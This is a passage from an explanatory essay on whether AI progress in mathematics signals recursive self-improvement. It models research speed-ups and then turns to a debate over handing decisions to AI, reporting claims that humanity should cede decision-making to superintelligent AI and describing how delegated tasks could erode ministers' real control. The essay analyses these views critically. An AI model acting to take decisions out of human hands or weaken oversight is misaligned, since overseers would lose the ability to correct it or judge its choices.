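Good's argument depends on machines that get better at building machines, and the results in mathematics are at most indirect evidence of that. Proving a theorem doesn't improve the model that proves it, just as winning at chess didn't improve AlphaZero's designers. Claude progressed quickly, failing at the Riemann hypothesis in August and succeeding by November, but the difference could come from a better model, more computing time or Alpöge's guidance. Even a better model could be the work of human engineers.

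A more direct measure would be the share of AI research that AI agents finish without help. A simple calculation shows the most that such a share could mean. If agents did a share f of all research instantly, and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as without agents. If f were a quarter, research would go about 1.33 times as fast, and if f were a half, twice as fast. The true gain would probably be smaller, because agents take time and somebody has to check their work. A share measured only on the tasks that staff hand over would also be misleading, since they would presumably hand over the tasks that suit agents best.

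The chips that run the agents could have run experiments instead, so a proper measure of the speed-up would subtract what researchers would have learned from those experiments.

An index of what the models can do is another possible measure, but a steady rise in it could hide a large contribution from AI. If AI doubles the amount of research while the remaining problems become twice as hard, the index rises at the same rate as before, although it would have slowed without AI. Thorstad's fishing pond analogy gives a reason to think this could realistically happen. A steady rise would therefore be good evidence that no explosion had begun, but weaker evidence that AI contributed little.

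The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is also ambiguous. It can mean AI that helps people build its successors, or a machine that designs its successor itself, which is what Good had in mind. A laboratory could benefit from AI help for years without coming close to building the machine Good described.

Even a large speed-up would not show that growth sustains itself. A single doubling of research speed, for example, would make progress faster without making it keep accelerating. Self-sustaining growth would require each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, even as the problems get harder and without a matching increase in staff and chips. It would be more informative to hold the number of researchers and chips constant and measure whether the time between equal improvements keeps shrinking.

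Early measurements might not settle the matter, since slow and explosive growth looked almost the same at the start of the toy model of returns to intelligence. In mathematics, at least, there is no sign yet of the sudden, local jump that Yudkowsky described, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is far ahead of the other. They published their December counterexamples two days apart. Williams says that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem about two months after OpenAI's.

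### Handing over decisions

Some mathematicians have drawn conclusions about control of AI from what they have seen in mathematics. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, announced that 42 mathematicians who are Fellows had written to the society's president about the speed of AI development. He argued that mathematicians can see the progress for themselves, so nobody can dismiss their worry as company hype. Their direct experience is a good reason to believe them about what the models can do. But whether such models will be dangerous depends on the models' goals and on what people let them do, and mathematicians have no special expertise in either.

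A dispute in November was about the second of these. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

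Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

One argument for the view that Axios attributed to the employees is that if a machine really made better medical or economic decisions than any person, people would sometimes die because humans insisted on deciding for themselves. But this argument assumes that the machine's goals match people's, and that people could tell if they didn't. Chess players can test an engine by playing against it, but nobody can replay a decade of economic policy to see whether the machine was right.

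Amodei's distinction answers part of this worry. A passenger in a driverless car doesn't steer but still chooses the destination. But delegated tasks accumulate. A government might let AI draft its budget, forecast the effects, and then advise on which of the AI's recommendations to follow. Each step looks like a task, but ministers might end up signing every document without being able to judge any of them. Their control would depend on whether they could refuse, and whether anyone still knew how to do the work if they did.

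Wang and Altman's position, "keeping humans in charge", also does not specify which humans. The Fields Medallists wrote that the effect of AI on mathematics will largely depend on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", by which they meant the companies. People outside those companies could lose any say over the future even if humans as a species remained in control.
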